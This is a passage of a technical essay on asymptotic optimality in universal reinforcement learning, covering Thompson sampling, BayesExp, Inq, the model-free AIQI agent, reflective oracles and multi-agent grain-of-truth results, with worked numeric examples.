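In *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, a shortened 2017 account of the result, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues think BayesExp explores more than reinforcement learning requires. BayesExp learns about every part of its environment, including parts it already knows to have low reward, while Thompson sampling visits only places that would give the highest reward in some environment it still considers possible.

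This focus has a drawback, which the same paper takes from work by Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári on bandits. Sometimes the most informative action is one that the agent already knows to be a poor choice in itself. Imagine 1,000 levers, exactly one of which gives a reward, and a sign that shows that lever's number but gives no reward for reading it. An agent that knows its environment does not need the sign, so reading it is not optimal in any environment that Thompson sampling could draw. An agent using Thompson sampling instead tries about 500 levers on average, which takes about 22,000 steps if each draw lasts 44 steps. Reading the sign provides about 10 bits of information at once, so BayesExp reads it and then pulls the right lever.

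Optimistic agents also favour promising environments, but they act as if they were in the most favourable one that still fits their experience, rather than drawing one. They too are asymptotically optimal in some classes of environments.

### A loss that keeps coming back

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues prove this with an example, developed with Stuart Armstrong, that uses geometric discounting with factor γ. In the true environment, action b gives a reward of 1/2 per step in the starting state. Action a gives no reward and takes the agent out of that state. From there, b returns the agent to the starting state without reward, while taking a again adds another step without reward. For each k = 1, 2, 3, ..., the class also contains an environment in which taking a twice in a row after step k makes a reward of 1 reachable.

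The agent cannot rule out the environments with large *k* until it has taken action *a* twice at a late enough step. Until then, each of these environments keeps at least its prior weight, so the agent has a fixed chance of drawing it. The agent therefore takes action *a* twice infinitely often with probability 1.

Consider the moment after the first a. In the true environment the best action is now to turn back with b, which gives one step without reward and then 1/2 for ever, a value of γ/2. But an agent that chose a must have drawn an environment in which a second a is worthwhile, and it carries out that plan. It gets nothing for two steps before it can return, so its value is at most γ²/2. The gap is at least

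γ/2 − γ²/2 = (γ − γ²)/2,

or 0.045 for γ = 0.9. The gap returns to this level infinitely often and so cannot converge to zero.

The example is consistent with optimality in mean because attempts at action a become extremely rare. Suppose the true environment has a prior of 1/2 and the environment for k has a prior of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. After the agent has tried action a twice around step 10, the chance that a given draw leads to another attempt is about one in a thousand. After an attempt around step 1,000, that chance is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

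The loss arises because the agent commits to its guess for an entire horizon. Leike and colleagues expected that drawing a new environment at every step could give strong optimality, but only under strong assumptions about discounting. Leike adds that drawing so often would be very inefficient in practice.

### Rare mistakes that last a long time

The theorem on optimality in mean places no condition on the discount function, so it also covers the weights 1/(k(k+1)), under which no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. The proof works because it depends only on the probability of a bad draw, while weak optimality also depends on how long the consequences last.

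The up/down environments from the proof about growing horizons show the difference. The class consists of the true environment μ and, for each T, an altered version in which choosing down at every step from some t ≥ T to 2t unlocks a reward of 1. The agent is a Thompson sampler with weights 1/(k(k+1)).

If the agent draws an altered version at step t, after T has passed, that version's optimal policy is to choose down from then on. The agent follows this policy for at least t steps once the tolerance is below 1/2, and for 9t steps when the tolerance is 0.1, so it chooses down until step 2t or later. As in the proof for deterministic policies, this run raises the average gap back to at least 1/64. The agent can rule out the altered versions only through such runs, so with probability 1 it makes infinitely many of them, and its average gap does not converge to zero.

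At any given late step, however, the agent is very unlikely to be in a run, so the expected gap still goes to zero. The earlier bandit agent, which pulled the worse arm for long stretches with probability 1/n, had the same combination of properties.

### Is Thompson sampling weakly optimal under slower horizons?

The example rules out a guarantee of weak optimality that holds for every countable class and every discount function. It does not apply to geometric discounting or to other horizons that grow more slowly than the agent's age, where BayesExp succeeds. Leike and colleagues explicitly left the question open for those cases in 2016, as did Leike's thesis later that year.

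Several later works write as if it were known that Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) introduces BayesExp and Thompson sampling as agents that explore to obtain weak asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues stated in 2019 that the 2016 paper had shown Thompson sampling to be weakly optimal in all computable environments, and in 2020 they cited the same paper when they again called it weakly optimal. But the theorem in the 2016 paper concerns optimality in mean, and neither notion implies the other. The shortened account from 2017 claims only optimality in mean. So does Catt's thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), although Catt co-authored both papers with Cohen. Its summary calls BayesExp weakly optimal and Thompson sampling optimal in mean.

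The later statements therefore do not settle the question. A positive answer seems likely for geometric discounting, because the horizon is short compared with the agent's age. A single bad draw wastes little time, and the agent soon draws again. If the chance of a bad draw goes to zero along almost every history, the share of time wasted should also go to zero. The 2016 proof shows that a bad draw is improbable at any given late step. A proof of weak optimality would have to use this to bound the share of time that bad draws take up in a single history.

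## Can any agent's value converge to the optimum in every computable environment?

An agent's value can converge to the optimum in every computable environment if the agent acts partly at random and its horizon stays bounded. Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2019 with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, but until Inq it was unknown whether a policy that acts partly at random could be.

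### What randomness changes

The value of a policy is an expectation, and if the policy is randomized, that expectation is also taken over the agent's own future random choices. A mistake that the agent will make at the next step with probability 1/1,000 therefore lowers its value by only a thousandth as much as the same mistake would if it were certain.

Cohen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bandit with two levers that give a reward with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, under geometric discounting. Weak optimality requires the share of pulls that go to the better lever to approach 1. Strong optimality requires the probability that the agent's next pull is of the better lever to approach 1. Both definitions allow the agent to keep pulling the worse lever occasionally, indefinitely.

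In the environment μ from the deterministic impossibility proof, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that chooses down with probability 1/t at each step t, and up otherwise, has an expected loss of at most 1/(2t) at every step from t onwards. The gap between its value and the optimum at step t is therefore also at most 1/(2t), which is 0.0005 at step 1,000 and 0.0000005 at step 1,000,000. But with probability 1 the agent still chooses down infinitely often, because its choices are independent and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

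The agent still loses a reward of 1/2 on each of those downs, but the gap never includes the full loss. Before the toss, the loss is weighted by its probability. Afterwards, it is in the past, and value includes only future reward. A deterministic agent's history already fixes its next action, so the loss is not weighted by a probability, and the gap just before each down is at least 0.05.

The impossibility proof relied on a step T after which the agent never again starts a long run of downs, and on a better reward that can be reached only through such a run. There may be no such step for an agent that keeps tossing coins.

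### Why a fixed schedule is not enough

Exploring with probability 1/t at each step produces too few long runs of exploration. In the altered environment ν from the same proof, with the same discounting, the agent has to choose down three times in a row to unlock the better reward. If the agent decides independently at each step whether to explore, the probability that such a run starts at step t is about 1/t³, and these probabilities have a finite sum. After step 1,000, the expected number of such runs is about 0.0000005.

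Reducing exploration more slowly solves this problem. If the agent explores with probability 1/ln t at step t, exploratory runs of any fixed length occur infinitely often, and the gap in μ still goes to zero. At step 1,000,000, the probability of exploring is about 0.07 and the gap is below 0.04.

Rare opportunities are harder to catch. In the earlier example, up always gives 1/2 and down gives 1 only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. An agent that misses those steps can still be weakly optimal, but not strongly optimal, because the gap returns to at least 0.05 at each one. Cohen and colleagues point out that a slower schedule may still miss even rarer events.

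A program can defeat any computable exploration schedule that falls to zero. It searches for a step at which the probability of exploring is below 1/200, then a later one at which it is below 1/400, then 1/800 and so on, and rewards down only at those steps. These probabilities add up to less than 1%, so an agent that tries down only when it explores has at least a 99% chance of never seeing the reward.

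### How Inq explores

Inq's probability of exploring depends on how much there is to learn. Eventually, most of its actions are the ones AIXI would take from the same history, which have the highest expected reward under the mixture. The others come from what Cohen and colleagues call expeditions. An m-step expedition is a plan that specifies an action for everything that might happen over m steps. Inq ranks expeditions by expected information gain, the measure BayesExp also uses.

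For each length m, Inq considers the most informative expedition that starts now. It also considers those that were the most informative one step ago, two steps ago, and so on up to m − 1 steps ago, and works out what each of them prescribes for the present step. It takes the action prescribed by the m-step expedition from k steps ago with probability

ρ(m, k) = min{1/(m²(m+1)), η · G(m, k)},

where G(m, k) is the information gain that the agent expected from that expedition at its start, and η is a positive constant.

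The first term in the minimum is a cap that keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. There are m possible values of k for each length m, so expeditions of that length get at most

m · 1/(m²(m+1)) = 1/(m(m+1)) = 1/m − 1/(m+1).

One-step expeditions get at most 1/2 of the total probability, two-step expeditions at most 1/6, and ten-step expeditions at most 1/110. Over all lengths, these limits sum to (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + … = 1. Any remaining probability goes to the action with the highest expected reward.

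The second term deals with rare opportunities. Suppose Inq gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment where down is never rewarded, and 1/2 to one where it is rewarded at widely spaced steps. Trying down at one of those steps would tell the two apart, which gains one bit of information. With η = 1 the cap applies, and Inq tries down there with a probability of at least 1/2. Its chance of missing ten such steps in a row is at most 1 in 1,024, however far apart they are.

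If the second environment has a weight of 0.001, trying down at one of its special steps gives about 0.011 bits of information in expectation, so Inq does it with a probability of at least 0.011. Inq's observations between special steps don't change the weights, so this probability doesn't shrink while it waits. AIXI would choose up, because down has a 0.1% chance of gaining 1/2 and a 99.9% chance of losing 1/2.

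### Why Inq never commits to an expedition

Inq has to choose its actions on m separate occasions to complete an m-step expedition. Cohen and colleagues concede that this may seem inefficient, but an agent that committed to the whole expedition in advance would not be strongly optimal.

If Inq committed itself to three downs in μ, the other two would be certain after the first, and the gap would be 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095. This would happen on every such expedition, however rarely Inq started one. Thompson sampling fails to be strongly optimal for the same reason, because it follows its guess for a whole horizon. An agent that makes a separate toss for each step is still unlikely to take the second step of an expedition after taking the first.

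Only commitments that the agent could still break cause this problem. In the environment from Orseau's proof, an agent that starts a search at step 1,000,000 gets no reward for the next 132 steps. Once the search has begun, no policy can avoid those steps, so they don't add to the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value.

Inq considers expeditions that began at earlier steps as well as new ones, because otherwise it might never complete one. If it considered only new expeditions, it could start another at every step. With the older ones included, it completes an m-step expedition with probability at least ρᵐ, where ρ is the probability of taking the expedition's first action. For a three-step expedition with ρ = 0.01, this lower bound is one in a million.

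For longer expeditions, the guaranteed probability is much smaller. The cap for a ten-step expedition is 1/1,100, so the guaranteed probability is at most about 1 in 10³⁰. With a discount factor of 0.9, an expedition has to last 44 steps to cover 99% of the remaining weight, and the guaranteed probability is then at most about 1 in 10²¹⁷. Inq's actual chance of completing an expedition may be higher, because the reward-maximising action or another expedition can happen to involve the same moves, but the proof doesn't use this.

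### The proof

As with any Bayesian agent, the posterior weight of the true environment μ stays above some positive level with probability 1. The rest of the proof shows that Inq eventually has almost nothing left to learn.

Consider the most informative three-step expedition at some step, and let ρ be the probability that Inq takes its first action. Inq completes the expedition with a probability of at least ρ³, and the expected information gain from completing it is at least ρ/η. Information gain is never negative, so Inq's own behaviour over those three steps has an expected gain of at least ρ⁴/η. Adding up these gains over every third step counts no information twice, and the total cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. The same argument for any length m gives

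E(Σ ρ(m, 0)ᵐ⁺¹) ≤ m · η · (entropy of the prior) / w(μ),

where the sum runs over all time steps, the expectation is taken in the true environment, and w(μ) is that environment's prior weight. If a sum of non-negative terms has a finite expectation, then it is finite with probability 1, so its terms go to zero. For each length m, the probability of exploring in this way therefore goes to zero.

Suppose the prior has an entropy of 10 bits, the true environment has a prior weight of 0.001, and η = 1. The bound for one-step expeditions is then 10,000, so their probability exceeds 0.1 on at most a million steps in expectation. For three-step expeditions the bound is 30,000, which guarantees only that their probability exceeds 0.01 on at most three trillion steps in expectation.

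The total probability of exploring must also go to zero, and it is a sum over infinitely many expedition lengths. Because of the caps, expeditions of 200 steps or more have a combined probability of at most 1/200. Shorter expeditions account for only 19,900 combinations of m and k. The probability of each goes to zero, so their sum eventually stays below 1/200 and the total stays below 0.01. The same reasoning works for any other positive threshold.

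Inq's predictions must then become accurate for every course of action of a given length, including those it has not taken. Suppose the mixture's probability for an outcome kept being wrong by 0.1 for some three-step plans. The divergence between the true predictions and the mixture's would be at least 0.1² = 0.01 each time. If the posterior weight of the true environment never fell below 0.1, such a plan's expected information gain would be at least 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 bits, and the best three-step expedition would have at least as much. With η = 1, the probability of starting that expedition would keep returning to 0.001 or more, which contradicts the fact that it has to go to zero.

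The last step turns accurate forecasts into a high value. For a small ε, choose m so large that rewards more than m steps away can change the value by at most ε. At late steps, the forecasts for the next m steps are accurate enough to add an error of at most ε more. Write π_μ for the optimal policy in the true environment and π_ξ for the Bayes-optimal policy. Leaving out the history, which is the same throughout,

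V(π_μ, μ) ≤ V(π_μ, ξ) + 2ε ≤ V(π_ξ, ξ) + 2ε ≤ V(π_ξ, μ) + 4ε.

The middle inequality holds because π_ξ has the highest value in the mixture. Inq follows π_ξ except when it explores. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.001, m is 66. If the total probability of exploring is at most 0.00001 at each of those 66 steps, Inq follows π_ξ throughout with probability above 0.999. Its value is then within 0.005 of the optimum. Waiting long enough can make both ε and the probability of exploring as small as one likes, so the gap goes to zero with probability 1.

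The theorem assumes that the true environment is in the class and has positive prior weight. It also assumes a bounded horizon, meaning that for each ε a single m works at every step. Geometric discounting satisfies this. Cohen and colleagues say that the finite entropy of their prior "facilitates analysis", but they need it to prove that exploration fades. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and no limit on the damage that exploration may do.

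### Does the horizon have to be bounded?

If the horizon grows without limit, the last step of the proof fails. Inq's forecasts become accurate for any fixed number of future steps, but not necessarily for a number that grows with the agent's age. Suppose its forecasts at step t for the next m steps have an error of m/t. At step 1,000,000, the error is 0.00001 for the next 10 steps but 1 for the next million. Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), those million steps carry half of the remaining weight.

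Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would not be strongly optimal with such a horizon. They also "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments. This would include agents whose horizons grow much more slowly than their age, as in the square-root case, where BayesExp is weakly optimal. If they are right, one has to assume at least a computable environment and a bounded horizon to get strong optimality.

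Known results don't settle this question. Leike and colleagues' theorem on Thompson sampling holds for every discount function, so the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimum can go to zero even when the horizon grows. An impossibility proof would have to rely on the difference between a gap that is probably small at any given late step and one that eventually stays small.

The obvious candidates for such a proof are the environments Lattimore and Hutter used to show that no deterministic agent can be even weakly optimal under the weights 1/(k(k+1)). In those environments, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4, but choosing down at every step from some late enough step t to step 2t may unlock a reward of 1. Thompson sampling also fails there, because it commits to the whole run of downs.

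An agent that makes the run in stages can succeed in all of them. At each step 2ⁿ, it begins a run of downs that would last until step 2ⁿ⁺¹, split into k equal stages. Before each stage it tosses a fair coin, and at the first tails it chooses up again until the next power of 2. If it ever finds the higher reward, it chooses down from then on.

A single stage carries at most 1/k of the remaining weight, and the agent is never likely to have many stages ahead, so the gap in μ is at most about 1/k even with all later runs included. The chance of completing the run is 2⁻ᵏ. If k grows like log₂ n, the gap goes to zero, while the chance of completing the nth run is roughly 1/n, so with probability 1 the agent completes infinitely many runs and finds the higher reward if there is one. Progress is very slow, since k reaches 10 only at a step whose number has 309 digits.

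This agent is designed for one small family of environments, so it doesn't refute the suspicion about the class of all computable ones. But it means that an impossibility proof for random agents would need different environments from the ones that defeat deterministic agents.

The question still appears to be open. Catt repeated it in 2022, along with the question of whether a modified Inq could handle a growing horizon. In 2026, Kim and Lee proved a related guarantee for a different agent, that its value eventually stays within a chosen ε of the optimum. They extended it beyond geometric discounting, but only to discount weights that eventually shrink by at least a fixed factor at every step, which again keeps the horizon bounded.

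### Inq in grid worlds

The full version of Inq cannot be run because it weighs every computable environment, so Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation. They compared it with approximations of BayesExp and Thompson sampling in AIXIjs, a program for simulating such agents. Each agent moved around a square grid with one reward dispenser. Entering the dispenser's cell gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The grids were 10 by 10 or 20 by 20 cells, the discount factor was 0.99, and the results were averages over 50 simulations.

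The approximate Inq started with equal weights on all the environments in a small class. It planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by sampling possible futures instead of working through all of them. It used 600 samples and looked six steps ahead. For expeditions, the search used information gain in place of reward. Expeditions could also last at most six steps, so their probabilities could add up to at most 6/7. The constant η was 1, after small values had worked well.

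On the smaller grid, Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On the larger one, it matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues suggest that Thompson sampling often drew an environment in which the dispenser was too far away for the planner to reach, and then moved at random. Inq and BayesExp always had an incentive to visit cells they had not yet seen.

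If that explanation is right, the advantage over Thompson sampling comes largely from the approximation. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 459 steps account for 99% of the remaining discount weight, and the first six for only about 6%. Opposite corners of the larger grid are 38 moves apart. An exact Thompson sampler would plan far enough ahead to walk to the dispenser it had guessed, and would learn about the cells on the way.

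The experiments support the more modest claim that exploring for information is practical when the class of environments is small. They don't test the distinctive part of Inq's guarantee, because exploring a grid well amounts to visiting new cells, and simpler methods are already asymptotically optimal in many environments with fully observable states. Cohen and colleagues designed Inq for environments that keep entering completely new states, such as a conversation between a chatbot and a person.

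## Does such an agent need a model of its environment?

AIXI, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq are model-based agents, which weigh a class of possible environments against their experience and plan inside them. Much practical reinforcement learning is model-free, so the agent learns how much reward each action tends to bring and never predicts what it will observe. It was an open problem whether a model-free agent could be asymptotically optimal in general environments. Kim and Lee solved a version of it in 2026 with AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which can meet the ε-version of strong asymptotic optimality for any ε above zero chosen in advance.

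### Predicting reward directly

At each step, AIQI predicts, for every available action, how much discounted reward it will collect if it takes that action now and then carries on as usual. It does this without searching through possible futures. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability τ it picks an action at random.

The predicted quantity is the return over the next H steps,

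(1 − γ) · (rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + γ² · rₜ₊₂ + …),

where the sum has H terms and γ is the discount factor. AIQI rounds this number down to a multiple of 1/M. With γ = 0.9, H = 66 and M = 1,000, a constant reward of 0.5 gives a return of about 0.4995, which AIQI records as 0.499. There are then only 1,000 possible returns to predict.

Like AIXI, AIQI predicts with a Bayesian mixture, but the mixture is over return-predictors instead of environments. A return-predictor gives a probability for each possible return, based on the history, some earlier returns and the action under consideration. AIQI shifts weight towards the return-predictors that gave high probabilities to the returns it received. It never scores them on how well they predict observations. A return-predictor may simulate the whole environment internally, but AIQI's definition doesn't require it to.

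With H = 66, the return of step 934 is complete only after the reward of step 999, so at step 1,000 the returns of the last 65 steps are still incomplete. A Bayesian sequence predictor cannot work with a history that has missing returns, so Kim and Lee insert a return only every N steps, with N at least as large as H. If N is 104, the predictor at step 1,000 uses the returns of steps 896, 792, 688 and so on. The return of step 896 depends on rewards up to step 961, so it is already complete. At step 1,001, a different predictor uses the returns of steps 897, 793 and so on. AIQI therefore needs N predictors, and each learns from only one return in N.

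### The settings the theorem requires

AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal in a class of environments if its predictors satisfy the grain-of-truth condition explained below and its four settings are strict enough. The table lists the settings for a discount factor of 0.9.

| Setting | Condition | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of random actions | τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10 | at most 0.1% | at most 0.01% |
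| Number of return levels | M ≥ 10/(ε(1 − γ)) | at least 1,000 | at least 10,000 |
| Steps in a return | rewards after H steps carry at most ε(1 − γ)/10 of the weight | H = 66 | H = 88 |
| Steps between inserted returns | N ≥ H + log(ε/5)/log γ | at least 104 | at least 147 |

### From accurate predictions to near-optimal actions

If the mixture gives positive weight to the true probabilities of AIQI's returns, AIQI's predictions converge to those probabilities with probability 1, for the same reason that AIXI's forecasts of its own path become accurate. AIQI then usually picks an action that is nearly optimal given how it will behave afterwards.

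That can still be a poor action if the agent's later behaviour is poor. Suppose an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.2 per step, or spend one step walking to a gate for no reward. It can then open the gate for a reward of 1 or turn back for no reward, and both actions lead home. Repeatedly walking to the gate and opening it has a value of about 0.47, while always staying at home has a value of 0.2. But an agent that always turns back at the gate is right to stay at home, because walking to the gate, turning back and then staying at home has a value of only 0.16.

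AIQI corrects such habits starting with the last step and working backwards. When a random action takes it to the gate, opening the gate and then staying at home is worth 0.28, while turning back is worth 0.18. Once its predictions reflect this, it opens the gate whenever it gets there. A single trip is then worth 0.25, which is more than 0.2, so AIQI starts leaving home on purpose.

The general proof uses the one-step gap, which is how much AIQI could gain by choosing only its next action perfectly and then continuing as usual. Kim and Lee show that

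gap to the optimum now ≤ one-step gap now + γ · (expected gap to the optimum one step later),

where the expectation follows a particular action, the one that gives the optimal policy its largest advantage over AIQI. Applying the inequality repeatedly replaces the unknown gap on the right with a sum of one-step gaps, each of which the proof can bound.

With the settings for ε = 0.1, the proof applies the inequality 39 times. The remaining gap then has a weight of 0.9³⁹, which is below 0.02. The rounding, the omitted rewards after 66 steps and the random actions each add at most 0.002 to a one-step gap. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, … sum to at most 10, so each source adds at most 0.02 in total. Prediction errors eventually add at most another 0.02, which brings the bound to 0.1.

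This argument is also why N has to exceed H. The proof requires using only returns that are complete now to assess predictions that AIQI would make at later steps. With N = 104 and H = 66, this is possible for the present step and the next 38.

### Why the random actions can't fade out

AIQI's predictions become accurate along the histories that it is likely to produce, but the inequality concerns a plan that AIQI may almost never carry out. AIQI's random actions extend this accuracy to the plan. With two actions and τ = 0.001, AIQI takes each action with a probability of at least 0.0005, whatever the history, so it carries out any given plan of 39 actions with a probability of at least 0.0005³⁹, or about 10⁻¹²⁹. A serious error along such a plan would add at least a tiny fixed amount to the average error along AIQI's own path. Since that average goes to zero, the error along the plan must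 also go to zero.

If τ shrank over time, this lower limit would shrink too, and the average error might never fall far enough below it. For example, in the earlier environment that rewards three downs in a row, an agent that explores independently with probability 1/t will probably never make such a run by exploration after step 1,000. AIQI explores at a constant rate, so a random run of three downs has a chance of at least one in eight billion at each step, and with probability 1 it happens infinitely often.

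AIQI's exploration causes a permanent loss. If one lever always pays 1 and the other 0, AIQI's gap stays at 0.0005. If a reward of 1 requires the last 20 actions to be correct, one wrong action can lose 20 rewards, and the gap is about 0.004 even when AIQI has just made 20 correct choices. Lowering τ reduces the loss but makes AIQI try rare plans even less often. Inq's gap goes to zero because it explores less as it has less to learn, but it uses its beliefs about environments to calculate how much is left to learn. Kim and Lee leave more refined exploration for AIQI to future work.

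They also prove that, on the histories AIQI produces, its value in the Bayesian mixture of environments eventually stays within ε of the maximum. This holds for any prior that gives every environment in the class positive weight. An agent can therefore come close to Bayes-optimality, AIXI's defining property, without calculating the mixture.

### An agent that has to predict itself

AIXI has to predict its environment, whose response to an action does not depend on AIXI's beliefs. AIQI predicts its return, which depends on its later actions and so on its own predictions. The grain-of-truth condition requires AIQI's mixture to give positive weight to the correct probabilities of the returns that AIQI will receive while using that mixture.

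The class of all computable return-predictors may not contain the correct probabilities. Those probabilities depend on AIQI's behaviour, which is generally not computable because no program can compute the mixture of all the predictors in the class. Adding the correct probabilities to the class would change the mixture and therefore AIQI's behaviour, which would change the correct probabilities again.

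Kim and Lee avoid this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program produces a given output with probability above a given threshold. The program being queried about may also use the oracle, and may even be the one making the query.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains how the oracle avoids contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program outputs α with probability above 1/2, then outputs β if the answer is yes and α if it is no. A fixed answer of yes or no would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly 1/2. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs α half the time,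 so the probability is exactly 1/2 and a random answer is allowed.

The oracle also fills in the missing probability for programs that sometimes run forever. If a program outputs α with probability 0.3, outputs β with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle assigns α a fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5 and gives the rest to β.

A program with access to the oracle can also compare actions. To compare an action of value 0.7 with one of value 0.5, it can give the oracle a program that outputs the first action with probability (1 + 0.7 − 0.5)/2 = 0.6, and ask whether this probability is above 1/2. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, so AIQI has to be allowed to break ties at random.

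With the oracle, a program can therefore calculate AIQI's mixture, its actions and the probabilities of its returns. These all belong to one class, so the grain-of-truth condition holds in every computable environment. An ordinary program cannot reproduce the oracle exactly, but Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. For these, a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's answers, but its output never shows how close they are.

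### Several universal agents together

From one agent's point of view, the other agents are part of the environment. If they are as sophisticated as the agent itself, that environment may not be computable, so an agent that considers only computable environments may give it no weight. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the idea of a grain of truth to address this problem in 1993. They studied players who repeat a known game forever and hold Bayesian beliefs about one another's strategies. If these beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they give some weight to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

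It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Wyeth and colleagues describe a small class for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some chosen step and then defects, but it switches to permanent defection earlier if the opponent defects first. Whatever a player believes about the opponent's chosen step, some strategy in the class is a best response.

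Theorems by John Nachbar from 1997 and 2005 seemed to rule out much richer classes. One of their conditions is that for every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the random strategy gives at least some fixed probability. The class of strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle violates this condition. It contains a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of these programs, so at some step it takes an action to which this strategy gives probability zero.

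Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this class in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) to show that agents using Thompson sampling converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues completed the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, where the players know the game and simply maximise expected reward.

One of their examples is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match and the second wins if they differ, so a predictable player will lose. If the players care almost only about the current round, they end up choosing each side with a probability of about 1/2. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise. The players do so here because the two sides can have exactly equal value, in which case the oracle's random answers determine the choice.

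The result for Thompson sampling also covers players who know neither the rules nor that other players exist. For every ε, the probability that a player's policy is within ε of the best response goes to 1. Kim and Lee prove a related result for AIQI agents whose settings meet the theorem's conditions for a tolerance of ε/2. With probability 1, all of these agents eventually stay within ε of their best responses, whereas Thompson samplers may still be further away on rare occasions. However, the designer of the AIQI agents must choose ε in advance.

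Both results require all the agents to use the same reflective oracle, which leaves a large gap between theory and practice. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify, although they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. Convergence to a Nash equilibrium also doesn't guarantee the players a good outcome. For example, defecting forever is an equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

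The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study can avoid that outcome against copies of themselves. They also use reflective oracles, but hold joint beliefs about their own actions and everyone else's. If two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, each can treat its own choice as evidence that the other will choose the same. Both then cooperate, because they prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a Nash equilibrium, each player treats the other's choice as fixed, and both defect. Meulemans and colleagues' agents therefore converge to a different kind of equilibrium, which allows for similarities between agents.

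### Self-AIXI and its repair

AIQI grew out of Self-AIXI, an agent that models its environment but does not plan (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023, *Self-Predictive Universal AI*). Self-AIXI combines AIXI's mixture of environments with a mixture of policies, which learns from the agent's past actions to predict its later ones. It estimates how much reward each action would bring if the agent then behaved as the policy mixture predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Catt and colleagues argued that its expected performance converges to AIXI's.

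Their proof relies on two assumptions that they did not prove. One is that the self-model's class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy, which is another grain-of-truth condition. Wyeth and colleagues later used reflective oracles to construct such a class.

The other assumption limits how much worse things may get when the agent departs from its usual behaviour. The expected gap to the optimum after the worst possible action must be less than 1/γ times the expected gap after the agent's own action, or about 1.11 times for γ = 0.9. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds except in some exotic classes. Wyeth and colleagues object that nobody has shown it for any combination of policies and environments, and Kim and Lee credit Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) with noting that the proof's assumptions are unjustified.

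Self-AIXI can fail in the example with the gate. Suppose it knows this environment perfectly, but its self-model gives a probability of 95% that it would turn back at the gate and then stay at home. It then estimates that a trip is worth at most 0.18, so it stays at home, which is worth 0.2. It would open the gate if it got there, but it never does, so it never corrects its self-model. AIXI would instead plan the whole trip in advance and go. For the policy that the self-model predicts, the gap to the optimum is about 0.27 at home and 0.33 at the gate. The gap at the gate is about 1.2 times the gap at home, which is more than the proof allows.

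Kim and Lee repair Self-AIXI by making it act at random with a constant probability τ, as AIQI does. With τ = 0.001, the agent in the example walks to the gate about once every 2,000 steps, sees itself open it, and learns to expect this. They prove that the repaired agent is asymptotically ε-optimal, with an ε that depends on τ. The proof still needs the grain-of-truth condition, but not the assumption about unusual behaviour. Because observations and actions arrive without delay, the agent does not need to insert returns at intervals. The result is also stronger than the original theorem's claim, since an agent that only matched AIXI would fail in the same environments where AIXI stops exploring too early.

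### Learning from someone else's history

AIXI has one advantage over AIQI. If a class of environments admits a self-optimizing policy, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class can learn to act optimally from a history that another policy produced. AIQI learns from such a history how much reward the other policy obtains after each action, which may differ from what AIQI itself could obtain.

Kim and Lee prove this with an environment made of short episodes. In a version with two-step episodes, the agent receives a reward only at the second step. The reward is 1 if it takes action 1 twice, 0 if it takes action 1 and then a different action, and 0.3 if it starts with any other action. Suppose the policy that produced the history follows an initial action 1 with a second action 1 only 15% of the time. Starting with action 1 then gives an average reward of 0.15, so AIQI chooses to start with a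 different action. Apart from the effects of its rare random actions, it receives 0.3 per episode, although it could receive 1 by taking action 1 twice.

An agent with a model of this environment would calculate that taking action 1 twice is better, no matter how rarely the other policy did so. If AIQI produced its own history, it would learn to take action 1 at the second step, and would then predict a higher return from starting with action 1. AIQI can do without an explicit model only because it keeps trying actions itself.

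### Tests on three small games

Kim and Lee also tested a computable approximation of AIQI against an existing approximation of AIXI on three games. Both use context tree weighting, an efficient method that averages predictions based on different amounts of recent history. The AIXI approximation uses it to predict the environment and then searches through simulated futures, running 200 simulations per decision in two of the games and 40 in the third. The AIQI approximation uses it to predict returns and needs no search.

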